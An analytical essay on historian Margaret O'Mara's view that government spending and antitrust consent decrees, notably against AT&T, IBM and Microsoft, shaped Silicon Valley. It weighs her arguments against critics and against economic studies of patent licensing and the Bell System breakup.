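# Margaret O'Mara on Big Tech, antitrust and market power in AI

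## O'Mara's account of government and the technology industry

Margaret O'Mara is an American historian at the University of Washington who writes about the technology industry and its dealings with government. Her book *The Code: Silicon Valley and the Remaking of America* (2019) follows the industry from the 1940s to the rise of Big Tech, a term for the largest American technology firms, chiefly Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. She argues that government money and rules helped build the industry, and that antitrust cases later opened it to newcomers. Antitrust law prohibits monopolising a market, restraining trade and merging in ways that harm competition. More recently she has turned to artificial intelligence, and she sees the AI boom as strengthening the biggest firms rather than replacing them.

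Before writing about government, O'Mara served in the Clinton administration from 1993 to 1997, according to the University of Washington's *Margaret O'Mara* page, and was a policy analyst on Vice President Al Gore's staff from 1994 to 1996. In an interview, History News Network's *Investigating Technology and the Remaking of America*, she said that she worked for Gore on aid to poor urban neighbourhoods. She was not involved in the administration's work on the internet, which Gore led. She began her doctorate intending to study poverty, but while looking for the federal government's economic development policy of the 1950s, she decided that the policy that really mattered was military spending. This research led to *Cities of Knowledge* (2005), about universities as economic engines, whose account of Silicon Valley ends around 1970. *The Code*, written for general readers, continues the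 story to the present. She was a contributing opinion writer for the New York Times from 2019 to 2021, according to her own list, *Essays, articles, & op-eds*.

### How public money and public rules built the industry

Before the Second World War, the Santa Clara Valley, south of San Francisco, mostly grew fruit. It also had Stanford University and a few small firms that made radio and electronic equipment, including Hewlett-Packard. During the Cold War, the military spent heavily on small electronics and communication devices, which these firms already knew how to make. O'Mara told Niall Ferguson in a 2023 interview at the Hoover Institution that the Valley was almost entirely a defence economy for its first twenty years. Its biggest employer through the 1980s was Lockheed, which built missiles there.

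O'Mara's argument depends less on how much Washington spent than on how it spent the money. She told Good Authority, a politics site, that the spending was decentralised and competitive, and went to private contractors and universities. A young company could therefore win a contract. The space programme shows how this spending led to a commercial industry. NASA needed light, powerful circuits for the Apollo missions and placed large orders with Valley start-ups when the chips were still too expensive for private buyers. The volume pushed prices down until microchips could sell on the ordinary market.

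Research money took longer to have an effect. Frederick Terman, Stanford's dean of engineering and later its provost, had trained under Vannevar Bush, one of the designers of post-war federal science funding, and he expected the money to come. He rebuilt the curriculum around physics and engineering and courted both federal agencies and industry. O'Mara thinks Stanford's main contribution was the people it trained, more than its inventions. Other universities trained people too. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, Congress put tens of millions of dollars into scientific education, and the University of California charged almost no tuition in the 1960s. The historian W. Patrick McCray, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books (McCray (2019), in *Silicon Valley*), notes that O'Mara considers this general support for education perhaps more important to the Valley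 than the military's funding of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

Federal small-business legislation gave tax breaks and loan guarantees to early venture capitalists, who bought stakes in risky young companies. According to McCray, the government added three dollars for every dollar they raised. In 1978 the Valley's investors joined with Republicans to defeat President Carter's proposed increase in the tax on capital gains, the profit from selling an investment. They argued that a higher rate would deprive start-ups of money. *How Silicon Valley Broke the Economy*, a review in The Nation, calls that claim dubious.

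Changes in immigration law increased the supply of engineers. The Hart-Celler Act of 1965 ended more than forty years of racially restrictive quotas, and many of the people who then came from East and South Asia went to work in Silicon Valley. In 1990 Congress added the H-1B visa for skilled workers. O'Mara's account also includes immigrants who came before the 1965 act, such as Andy Grove, who arrived as a Hungarian refugee in 1956 and later ran the chipmaker Intel.

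### Why the founders remember a free market

The beneficiaries of this spending could overlook it largely because of how it was designed. American leaders deliberately sent public funds through private firms because central planning seemed too much like communism. An engineer at a contractor worked for a company, competed for business and might grow rich on its shares. The largest federal presence was also the least visible, since Lockheed's missile work was secret and its staff could not discuss it, nor could magazines put it on their covers. In OneZero's *The Hidden History of How the Government Kick-Started Silicon Valley*, O'Mara adds the cultural reason that the lone founder fits a story of rugged individualism Americans already liked to tell about their country.

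Some executives played down government support that they had sought or benefited from. By the mid-1960s, David Packard of Hewlett-Packard was praising unfettered markets to civic groups while the Valley's firms depended on federal contracts. In 1982, Steve Jobs of Apple lobbied Congress for large tax write-offs on computers donated to schools. The bill died in the Senate, but California passed a similar one, and Apple sent almost 10,000 machines to the state's schools. In 1996, Jobs told the Clinton White House that "Silicon Valley doesn't traditionally look for handouts". Robyn Klinger-Vidra, reviewing *The Code* for LSE Business Review, finds this pattern throughout the book, with executives praising laissez-faire in good years and asking Washington for a public-private research consortium when Japanese chipmakers overtook them in the 1980s.

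### Objections to the book

McCray accepts that federal money mattered but doubts that anyone can rank it above the other causes, because "the causal strands are profoundly entangled with one another". O'Mara's own evidence partly supports this objection. Boston had MIT and Harvard, whose leaders designed the federal research system, and by the end of the Cold War its economy depended more on defence than the Bay Area's did. If public money were enough, Boston should have outperformed the Valley, but its computer industry collapsed and did not recover. O'Mara attributes the difference partly to culture. Law firms and venture capitalists in the Valley had come to specialise in inexperienced founders, and they could help create a new generation of companies when the old one failed.

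O'Mara calls Silicon Valley an "entrepreneurial Galapagos", after the islands where species evolved in isolation. McCray thinks the image is wrong because the Valley had ties from the beginning to Washington, eastern banks and firms elsewhere. He has a point, and O'Mara partly concedes it when she describes to History News Network how people and money moved between Boston and the Bay Area.

Tom Kalil, who led technology initiatives in the Clinton White House, made a related point at a Computer History Museum event with O'Mara in July 2019. *The Valley and the “Swamp”* (Hackford, 2019) reports that he agreed the government had been a vital early customer, but said firms still had to turn research into working products and risk their own money doing it. These points are compatible with the thesis but limit it to something like "the industry would not have arisen in this form without the state",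 which is weaker than "the state built it". O'Mara seems comfortable with the weaker version. She told Ferguson that there was never a plan, and she describes one of California's great advantages, its refusal to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, as an accident of nineteenth-century law.

The Nation's reviewer, by contrast, finds the book too kind to the industry. The reviewer argues that O'Mara shows how militarism and market ideology shaped the industry but still tells a success story, in which the concentration of wealth is an unfortunate side effect. O'Mara told History News Network that she wanted to write neither cheerleading nor a call to burn it all down, and that she does not think historians should write jeremiads. Though not a reply to the review, these remarks defend her tone against its criticism, but they leave open whether the harms were side effects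 or part of the design. Her view of regulation depends a good deal on that question.

### The internet rules of the 1990s

Her best-known statement on regulation is "Letting the Internet Regulate Itself Was a Good Idea — In the 1990s", an article adapted from the book and published in the New York Times in July 2019. O'Mara (2019) argues that light regulation suited the internet when it was small and new but no longer suits the companies that grew large on it, and that lawmakers should "step back in" with care.

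The rules she means date from the early to mid-1990s. Until then the internet had been a non-commercial network, mostly for academics and defence employees. Gore, first as a senator and then as vice president, pushed to open it to business, and the administration let private companies build most of it. Congress chose not to regulate the internet as tightly as it had regulated radio, television and telephone service.

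O'Mara singles out Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an internet service as the publisher or speaker of material that somebody else posted. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be liable for it along with the writer, but a person libelled on a message board can generally sue only whoever wrote the post, not the company running the board. A site can therefore carry millions of users' messages without having a lawyer read each one.

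O'Mara calls this restraint wise for its time, mainly because there was so little to regulate. In 1994 about 25 million people used the internet and there were about 3,000 websites, according to figures a participant in the rule-making gave in The Hill. When Section 230 took effect, Google and Facebook did not exist, and Amazon's site was less than a year old. Technology companies were also weaker in Washington than the cable and telephone giants, and asked Congress to protect them from those companies. Bill Clinton and Newt Gingrich, the Republican speaker of the House, both went along, though they agreed on little else.

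By 2019 each of those conditions had reversed. O'Mara describes online platforms as more powerful than all other media, and their owners as the giants from whom others might need protection. She also thinks the people who wrote the rules failed to account for those who would exploit an open system. She told History News Network that few people in the early 1990s could have foreseen the results, but that is probably too generous. The Nation's reviewer recalls that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility responded to the administration's plans at the time by warning that a handful of corporations might take over the network, but the policy went ahead.

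The essay contains an older example of a warning that lawmakers missed. In 1966 Paul Baran, a computer scientist whose work later contributed to the internet, told a congressional hearing that networked computers would make personal information easy to copy, fake and spread. He proposed encrypting files, auditing systems at random and building in ways to detect abnormal requests for data. Congress was worried about the federal government's mainframes and paid little attention to what private companies might do. O'Mara concludes that lawmakers should listen to technical experts early and keep updating the law as the technology changes.

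O'Mara's essay gives advice about method but doesn't propose a replacement for Section 230 or the breakup of any particular company. When History News Network asked her about remedies, she said the choice belonged to lawmakers. Others reject even the general direction of her advice. An article in Real Clear Policy's *Policing the Internet*, promoted by the industry group NetChoice, says policing online content was a bad idea in 1996 and still is.

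### What the history does to the antitrust debate

O'Mara wrote the essay while President Trump was talking of suing Google and Facebook and Senator Elizabeth Warren was campaigning to break up the largest technology companies. On her account, the government had been involved in the industry throughout as customer, funder and regulator, and antitrust enforcement was among the policies that made the industry inventive. New regulation would therefore resume an old practice rather than interfere with an industry that had succeeded because the government stayed away.

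This answers one objection to regulation but not the others. Taking a company to court is very different from buying its chips, and a government's success as a buyer is no evidence that it will litigate well. In *Did the Military Build Silicon Valley?*, a podcast from the libertarian Cato Institute, Van Doren, Lécuyer and Matzko (2020) dispute a related inference, that government should spend more on innovation today because its money produced the internet or Silicon Valley. They call the history behind it simplistic. They do not name O'Mara, and her antitrust argument is about enforcement, not spending, but it has the same gap between what government did in the past and what it should do now.

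Paul Matzko had earlier interviewed O'Mara for the same series, in *Universities Built Silicon Valley*, and he closed the episode by interpreting her facts differently. He argued that post-war science worked because Washington paid private researchers instead of running its own laboratories, and that it worked better still after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own the patents on federally funded research. Matzko sees these as cases of government getting out of the way, while O'Mara counts a deliberate decision to regulate lightly as government action too. Both descriptions are fair, but if action and restraint both count as involvement, knowing that government was involved doesn't help a lawmaker choose between them. The lawmaker also needs evidence about particular interventions.

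In the same conversation, O'Mara argued that economic concentration can "quash innovation" and that some countervailing force has to leave room for the next generation of entrepreneurs. She compared the present to the early twentieth century, when railways, oil and steel had grown huge under light regulation and both parties turned against them. In her telling, Theodore Roosevelt was willing to let companies be big as long as they obeyed rules, while Woodrow Wilson wanted to break them up.

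American antitrust law, which dates from the Sherman Act of 1890, allows either approach. It forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up customers, and it forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting competitors out. It also lets the government block mergers that would substantially weaken competition. A company may still be large, or even hold a monopoly that it won with a better product. Much of the argument in court is about market power, a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals.

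When the government wins an antitrust case, the court has to choose a remedy. Suppose a railway owns the only line into a town and also owns a coal mine, and charges other mines more to carry their coal. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns, so the court would order the railway to sell the mine. A conduct remedy changes how the firm behaves, so the railway would keep the mine but have to carry everyone's coal at the same rate. Selling the mine is disruptive and hard to undo, but it removes the railway's motive to favor its own coal. A rate order is easier to impose, but the motive remains, so someone has to monitor the railway for years. A conduct remedy that matters especially in technology is compulsory licensing, which requires a firm to let others use its patents, free or for a set fee.

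Many cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. O'Mara contrasts breakups with consent decrees and credits the decrees with opening the industry to newcomers. A decree can itself order a breakup, however, or it can set rules for a company's conduct. The terms she singles out for praise are conduct rules, above all the compulsory licensing that the government won from AT&T and IBM in the 1950s.

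## What O'Mara draws from the AT&T, IBM and Microsoft cases

O'Mara set out her argument for these decrees most fully in a July 2019 Washington Post essay, *How antitrust laws can save Silicon Valley*, which the Sun Journal (2019) reprinted. Technology companies were responding to calls for breakups by warning that regulation would hand the market to China, and O'Mara uses the history of AT&T to answer both sides. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, and in 1956 the government used a court order to make it share its inventions without breaking it up. On her account, small companies could then use the most advanced electronics, while AT&T stayed very profitable and kept paying for research. Her example suggests that a government has options between breaking a company up and leaving it alone.

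### AT&T and the transistor

In 1913 AT&T faced a possible antitrust suit, and the Postmaster General wanted to bring telephones and telegraphs under federal control. The law professor Randal Picker (2019) describes in *The Arc of Monopoly* how the company escaped both threats by promising to sell Western Union, a telegraph firm it had recently bought, and to let other firms connect to its lines. O'Mara treats this agreement as the start of AT&T's life as a regulated monopoly. Lawmakers accepted a single company because they thought only a single network could connect everybody.

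AT&T had no serious rivals and plenty of military contracts, so it could afford a large research arm, Bell Labs. In December 1947, two Bell Labs scientists demonstrated the transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier that replaced the bulky vacuum tube. Modern chips consist largely of transistors.

The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949. O'Mara says the department was reacting to the company's moves into computers, at a time when Americans had seen large corporations help European fascism. Picker says the complaint had more to do with telephone bills. Regulators set telephone rates high enough to cover the phone companies' costs plus a return. Those companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, an unregulated manufacturer that AT&T also owned. If Western Electric charged $120 for a switchboard worth $100, callers would pay the extra $20 and AT&T would keep it.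 The government therefore asked the court to make AT&T give up Western Electric.

The two sides settled on 24 January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents for free and its future ones for a reasonable fee, on the same terms for everyone. The decree also barred AT&T from businesses outside communications, including computers. O'Mara omits this ban when she describes the settlement, although her later explanation of the breakup depends on it.

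The licences mattered because a patent owner can stop others from making the invention. A start-up with a better transistor design might still have needed AT&T's permission to produce it. AT&T was already selling transistor licences for $25,000 in the early 1950s, before the decree. *Missed Calls*, a newspaper account of the company's inventions, lists Texas Instruments, IBM, General Electric and the Japanese tape-recorder maker that became Sony among the buyers. O'Mara says the threat of a breakup made AT&T lower its prices. Picker thinks it may have, but adds that AT&T's military contracts required it to share information about the transistor with the armed forces, and that no single firm was likely to find every use for the device.

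Engineers could then take what they knew to new companies. O'Mara's example is William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, who left Bell Labs and started a semiconductor firm in Palo Alto. In Scholars Strategy Network's *The Past and Future of Big Tech* (2024), an interview recorded in 2021, she said he was a terrible person to work for. Eight of his engineers left in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild and Texas Instruments later developed silicon transistors and the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Picker thinks AT&T might have prevented this by enforcing its patents fully, though he doubts that the decree added much to the licences firms already had. But O'Mara quotes Gordon Moore, one of the eight and later a founder of Intel, as saying that the 1956 decree let the silicon chip business "really get started".

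Opponents of the settlement called it a slap on the wrist. AT&T kept Western Electric, which the government had wanted it to give up, as well as its laboratories and telephone network. A company spokesman said the lost royalties "will not have a significant effect on the company's future revenues". O'Mara uses this to argue that the harm a remedy does to a monopolist is a poor measure of its benefit to everyone else. The royalties mattered little to AT&T, but free use of the patents could be worth a great deal to a start-up.

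That is probably the best argument in the essay. But the critics were right that the decree did not resolve the original complaint. Western Electric kept supplying AT&T's phone companies, and other equipment makers kept complaining to the telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that AT&T refused to buy from them. If the decree opened a market, it was electronics, which the suit had not been about.

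### The 1984 breakup

In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach other companies' devices to their telephone lines, and in 1969 it made AT&T connect its network to MCI, a new long-distance company. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, charging that it was holding back its new competitors. The department again asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and this time it also wanted to split the long-distance business from the local phone companies.

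O'Mara gives much of the credit for pursuing the case to William Baxter, a Stanford law professor whom the Reagan administration put in charge of antitrust. Baxter was a free-market conservative who feared government overreach more than big companies, but he thought the case had merit and vowed to litigate it "to the eyeballs". O'Mara suggests that three decades at Stanford, as Silicon Valley grew up around him, helped shape his view. AT&T wanted to sell computers, which the 1956 decree prohibited. On 8 January 1982 (O'Mara's essay says late 1982), it agreed to the breakup in return for release from most of the old restrictions.

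The split took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T gave up 22 local phone companies, which American Heritage's *Breaking Connection* values at about $115 billion, three-quarters of the system's assets. The local companies were grouped into seven regional ones. AT&T kept the long-distance business and Western Electric, which the government had first tried to take from it 35 years earlier. The idea was that one local network could serve a town more cheaply than two, while several companies could compete to carry calls between towns. The new local companies had no long-distance service to favour, and they had to treat every carrier equally.

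The most famous result of the AT&T cases is the company's breakup, which is awkward for O'Mara. In her July 2019 New York Times essay, she says the breakup happened partly because AT&T wanted the freedom to enter new markets. That makes it a weak precedent for breaking up a company that resists. Picker agrees about the motive but notes that the trial was also going badly for AT&T.

In the Washington Post essay, she also credits the rules that came with the breakup. They barred the local companies from making telephone equipment and AT&T from selling online news and information. O'Mara thinks these limits left room for Cisco, which makes networking hardware, and for early online services such as CompuServe and AOL. This argument is less convincing because a rule that keeps local phone companies out of manufacturing makes sense only once they have been separated from Western Electric. It is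 therefore hard to credit the rule rather than the breakup.

### IBM, where the government got nothing

IBM signed its own consent decree the day after AT&T did. At the time, it dominated the market for tabulating machines, which processed data stored on punched cards. In 1936, the government had won a Supreme Court case against IBM for forcing customers to buy its cards along with its machines. The ruling did little to weaken IBM, which had about 90% of the market when the government sued again in 1952. The 1956 decree made IBM license its patents and offer its machines for sale. It also allowed for a structural remedy, under which IBM might have to give up part of the tabulating business if it still held more than half the market seven years later. IBM eventually agreed to give up some of its card-making capacity.

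In her New York Times essay, O'Mara cites this decree and AT&T's as examples of compulsory licensing. She does not mention the divestiture clause or that IBM, unlike AT&T, remained free to build computers. According to press reports, IBM held around 70% of the computer market by 1967, and Honeywell was next with 7.4%.

On 17 January 1969, in the last days of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, the Justice Department charged IBM with monopolising general-purpose computers. One of its main complaints was that IBM sold hardware, software and services for a single price. Customers who had already paid for IBM's software had little reason to buy anyone else's. Because there were few independent software companies, a rival that built good computers also had to write its own software. IBM began pricing hardware, software and services separately later in 1969, although one of its economists denied that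 the lawsuit was the reason. The trial opened in 1975, with the government seeking a breakup. The Reagan administration dropped the case in January 1982, when it also settled with AT&T, so the suit produced no remedy.

O'Mara says little about the IBM case. Her Washington Post essay mentions IBM only in passing, saying that the company, recently freed from antitrust enforcement, beat AT&T in personal computers. She said a bit more in Marketplace's *What can Facebook learn from the attempt to break up Microsoft?* in December 2020. There she argued that a long fight with the Justice Department makes a company less aggressive and less inclined to buy other firms, which creates room for competitors. She gave IBM, which spent 13 years in court, and Microsoft as examples.

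That is quite different from her argument about AT&T. Nobody ordered IBM to share anything in 1982, so if the second suit helped newcomers, it did so by making IBM cautious. The IBM suit does not fit her claim in the New York Times that these cases helped innovation through consent decrees.

### Microsoft and Netscape

Microsoft's Windows operating system ran most personal computers in the 1990s. In 1994 the company settled a government complaint about how it licensed an earlier system, MS-DOS. Its chief executive, Bill Gates, said that none of the people running its divisions would do anything differently. He was more worried about Netscape, a start-up whose browser gave ordinary people access to the web. In a May 1995 memo, he warned his executives that if people did most of their computing online, it would matter much less which operating system they had.

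Microsoft included its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. The Justice Department first sued over this as a breach of the earlier settlement, but Microsoft eventually won on appeal, according to Hardcore Software's *Split Up Microsoft*, an insider's memoir. On 18 May 1998 the department and 20 states brought a broader antitrust case, accusing Microsoft of abusing its market power to hold back competitors, especially Netscape. NPR (2019) traces this case to concerns from almost a decade earlier.

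The government won at trial, and in 2000 the judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. In June 2001 the appeals court unanimously agreed that Microsoft had broken the law to maintain its monopoly, but it rejected some other findings. It also overturned the breakup because the judge had not followed proper procedure in choosing a remedy. The Justice Department settled that November for rules on Microsoft's conduct. For example, Microsoft had to give other software makers technical information about Windows and could not punish computer makers for installing rival programs.

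O'Mara writes in the New York Times that Microsoft came out of the case "constrained and cautious", which gave new platforms more room. On Marketplace, the interviewer asked her about Gates's claim that the fight had cost the company a decade of innovation. O'Mara agreed that it had slowed Microsoft down, but said the claim could also be a bit of an excuse, because Windows and Office were making so much money that it was hard to give priority to anything new. Her answer is fair, but it weakens the Microsoft case as evidence for antitrust, because such a rich company might have missed the next technology even without a lawsuit.

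Technology executives make a similar point when they say the market corrects itself. O'Mara told Scholars Strategy Network that Netscape had already declined badly by the time of the breakup order, and that Microsoft later lost its lead because it fell behind in areas such as search. She still rejected the executives' conclusion, saying "I don't think the market takes care of itself". Companies exist to serve their shareholders, she argued, so somebody else has to represent the public. That is a reason to have regulation, but it doesn't show that the Microsoft lawsuit changed the outcome.

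### The platforms before Congress

On 29 July 2020 the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google appeared before the House antitrust subcommittee. The subcommittee's chairman, David Cicilline, said Americans should not bow before "the emperors of the online economy", according to the business newspaper IBJ. The title of O'Mara's New York Times essay that month, *The Last Days of the Tech Emperors?*, echoes the phrase.

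O'Mara was struck by how much Washington's mood had changed. At a 2013 hearing on Apple's tax avoidance, senators got sidetracked into praising its products. In 2018 the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee called Google "the story of the American dream". The 2020 hearing reminded her of the summer of 1965, when senators questioned car executives sharply about safety and helped bring about much stricter regulation of the industry. In an excerpt in *Are These Really the Last Days of the Tech Emperors?* (Low, 2020), she cautions that the dangers of technology are harder to see on an average day than those of cars. Someone using a search engine, for example, may never find out that a result is missing.

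The comparison with cars also suggests regulation as a remedy. Safety rules changed what carmakers could sell without breaking up the companies, and O'Mara would like to do much the same with technology.

She compared the platforms with Microsoft in the Marketplace interview, days after federal and state officials sued to break up Facebook. In 1998, she said, there was one giant and a lot of small companies, but now there were several giants, with so much cash and data that newcomers would find it harder to get in. She warned against assuming that a lawsuit would create space for new companies as it had before. This is an important limit on her argument, since slowing one company down helps start-ups less if another giant can take its place.

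### Sharing or separation

O'Mara ends her Washington Post essay with the remedy she prefers, which would let large companies stay large if they share their innovations widely, rules let small companies grow beside them, and the government steps in when it has to. She quotes Theodore Roosevelt, who said in 1912 that "there must be control in order to protect the people".

O'Mara does not say what Google or Amazon should have to share. With AT&T the answer was fairly obvious, because its inventions were described in public patents. A modern platform's advantage lies partly in data about its users, and in the Scholars Strategy Network interview she questioned whether companies should have the right to collect so much of it. Making Google share its data might help competitors, but it would conflict with that concern by giving more companies access to personal information.

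Elizabeth Warren's plan was much more specific. *Here's How We Can Break Up Big Tech* (Warren, 2019) proposed a law to stop companies with at least $25 billion in annual global revenue from owning both an online marketplace, exchange or other platform for third parties and a business that uses it. Amazon would have to separate its marketplace from Amazon Basics, its own product line, and Google would have to spin off its search engine. Warren also promised to appoint regulators who would undo past mergers, including Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and Amazon's purchase of Whole Foods.

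O'Mara and Warren both cite the Microsoft case. Warren says it helped clear a path for Google and Facebook, but the settlement did not break up Microsoft, so the case supports O'Mara's remedy better than Warren's. Warren is more persuasive about conflicts of interest. A company that runs a marketplace and also sells there has a reason to copy other sellers' products or list them lower on the page. Free patents would not help those sellers. The 1984 breakup of AT&T rested on similar reasoning about local and long-distance calls.

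A conduct rule could at least forbid the favouritism, and Warren's plan includes one. The plan would require every platform with more than $90 million in revenue to treat its users fairly and without discrimination, but would split only those above $25 billion. O'Mara's general approach comes close to treating the giants the way Warren's plan treats the smaller platforms.

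## Whether the old cases opened markets to new firms

O'Mara's argument depends on the antitrust cases having helped open markets to new firms. AT&T, IBM and Microsoft all lost ground to newer companies after the government sued them, but they might have lost it anyway. Alec Stapp (2020), a former fellow at the International Center for Law & Economics, makes this objection in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, a series of articles on the three cases.

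In Stapp's account, companies compete hard while a technology market is forming, until one of them wins. The winner then stays dominant until a different kind of product makes its own less important, as personal computers did to mainframes. The dominant firm tends to react too late to the new technology because its most profitable customers still want the old product. If Stapp is right, a lawsuit can hurt the dominant firm but does little for its successor, which would have come along anyway.

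Testing this requires some idea of what would have happened without the lawsuit. The 1956 AT&T decree is the easiest case to study because it freed AT&T's patents for others to use but left other companies' similar patents alone.

### What the free patents did

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited AT&T's. The decree made 7,820 patents free to use, but inventors who built on one still had to cite it, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on inventions. The economists matched AT&T's patents with other patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations by 1949. They used only AT&T patents published before the lawsuit, since the company might have changed what it patented afterwards. This left 4,533 AT&T patents and 70,180 others for comparison.

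From 1949 to 1954 the two groups were cited at almost the same rate. AT&T's patents began to receive more citations in 1955, when companies could already have known the likely terms of the settlement, and the gap closed in 1960, around the time the average patent in the sample expired. Between 1955 and 1960 other companies cited AT&T's patents 17% more than they otherwise would have. The absolute increase was small. A typical patent received about 0.135 citations a year instead of 0.115, which comes to roughly 940 extra citations in total if the effect was the same for all the freed patents.

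Most of the increase came from small newcomers. Young companies and individual inventors with few patents cited AT&T's patents 32% more, and everyone else only about 6% more. AT&T had preferred to swap licences with other patent owners, and start-ups had few patents to swap. This supports O'Mara's point that free patents can help a newcomer much more than they hurt a monopolist.

General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already swapped licences with AT&T and were not covered by the free licensing, did not cite its patents any more than before. This suggests that the increase in citations did not happen simply because AT&T's inventions became more popular in 1955. O'Mara's example of how knowledge spread, William Shockley leaving Bell Labs to start a company, fits the results less well, because citations by former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell. The increase came from people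 with no such connection. The former employees probably had good access to the technology already.

The increase was also confined to industries outside telecommunications, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. About 42% of the patents were mainly useful for telephone and telegraph equipment, but follow-on invention in that industry did not rise. In the 2020 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Competitors could use AT&T's designs for free but had hardly anyone to sell to, because AT&T's phone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones.

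This is a problem for O'Mara's preference for licensing over breakup. Licensing worked in industries where AT&T sold nothing and the decree barred it from entering. If Google or Amazon had to share technology with direct competitors, the situation would be closer to that in telephone equipment, where licensing failed.

In *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, Richard Langlois, an economist at the University of Connecticut, shares Picker's doubt that the decree did much even in electronics. The paper began as a talk at a forum of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He argues that the decree only formalised what AT&T was already doing. The phone companies funded Bell Labs from the rates they charged, so the laboratory had little need for royalties. AT&T also bought huge amounts of electronics, so it stood to gain if its suppliers improved on its inventions. Thirty-five firms paid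 to attend a Bell Labs symposium on the transistor in 1952.

Langlois is probably right about the transistor, which is O'Mara's main example. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that the transistor spread much faster once AT&T began licensing it and teaching other firms about it in 1952, and that a later cut in royalties had no further effect. But the government had been suing AT&T since 1949, and compulsory licensing was one of its demands, so AT&T may have shared the technology partly because of the lawsuit. Langlois's account also doesn't explain why citations to AT&T's other patents jumped in 1955. Before the decree, the company charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sales price, and ending them evidently mattered to small firms.

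### What the breakup did

The 1984 breakup opened the telephone equipment market, which the free patents had not done. AT&T's companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in fields where AT&T had been active with patenting in similar fields where it had not. They estimate that the breakup raised patenting by American inventors by 19% (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). AT&T and its former subsidiaries filed about 24% fewer patents, but the number of their most important patents did not fall.

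One likely reason is that a monopolist loses money when a new product replaces one it already sells. In *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) give the example of the answering machine. Bell Labs developed one in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it off the market because they thought it would make people use the telephone less.

David Moschella of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, credits the internet, mobile phones and other new technology with changing telecommunications, and blames the breakup for the decline of Bell Labs and Western Electric. The foundation discloses that it receives money from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which a new round of breakups would target. The comparison with similar fields answers part of his objection, because general technological progress should have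 raised patenting in those fields too, but it can't fully rule out a boom specific to telecommunications. The estimate also covers only patents filed up to 1990, which is too early to determine what happened to Bell Labs in the long run.

Jessica Melugin (2021) of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, objects in *U.S. Antitrust's Greatest Misses* that regulators had created AT&T's monopoly. She thinks the industry flourished because the government stopped protecting AT&T, not because of antitrust. Langlois similarly calls the breakup more an act of deregulation than of antitrust. They have a point about how the monopoly arose, but the FCC had already tried to let competitors in, and it took an antitrust suit to separate the local phone companies from Western Electric.

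Together, the AT&T studies suggest that licensing helps when newcomers lack only the technology, and that separation may be necessary when the incumbent also controls their access to customers. Schnitzer and Watzinger think a breakup of Big Tech could increase innovation if the companies control something competitors need and competitors are ready to enter.

### Whether the lawsuit restrained IBM

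O'Mara suggested on Marketplace that the antitrust suit against IBM helped newcomers by making the company more cautious. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who later advised President Biden on technology and competition policy, makes the full argument in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020). The policeman is the antitrust case, which Wu thinks made IBM's managers avoid anything that might look like an abuse of power.

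Wu's best evidence concerns software. IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, thought that bundling hardware and software clearly violated antitrust law and that IBM would lose if it had to defend the practice. Late in 1968 the chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to separate them, hoping to avoid a suit. The following June IBM offered 17 programs on their own for the first time. Wu takes this account largely from Watson's memoir.

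Melugin says there is "no hard evidence" that fear of the government led IBM to separate software from hardware. He points instead to the rising cost of writing software for its System/360 computers. His claim is hard to reconcile with Watson's memoir. Stapp thinks IBM would probably have separated the two anyway, since computer companies are always combining products and splitting them up again. Langlois accepts that the legal threat mattered but shows that IBM also had business reasons. Other companies had started selling equipment that worked with IBM's machines, and IBM had no good way to charge for software that customers ran on that equipment. Watts Humphrey, an IBM engineer involved in the decision, remembered both motives.

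Langlois concludes that the antitrust threat may have sped up a change that was coming anyway. Wu admits that nobody can know whether IBM would have made the change without the case, so their views are closer than they seem. They mainly disagree about whether getting a software industry sooner was worth much.

The evidence is weaker for the personal computer. IBM used Microsoft's operating system in its PC but let Microsoft sell it to other manufacturers, so companies such as Compaq could build compatible machines. Wu thinks fear of antitrust was one reason IBM agreed. Stapp quotes Bill Gates, who said Microsoft offered IBM a low fixed fee in return for the right to license the system to others. Wu replies that this explains what Microsoft wanted, but not why IBM, a far more powerful company, accepted it. Langlois argues that IBM could not imagine small computers threatening its main business,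 so it saw no harm in the concession.

Wu also points out that in 1986 IBM turned down a chance to buy 10% of Microsoft, reportedly because it worried about more antitrust trouble. But Langlois notes that IBM had paid $250 million for 12% of Intel in late 1982, less than a year after the government dropped its case. That purchase is hard to reconcile with the idea that IBM was too afraid of antitrust action to buy into its suppliers.

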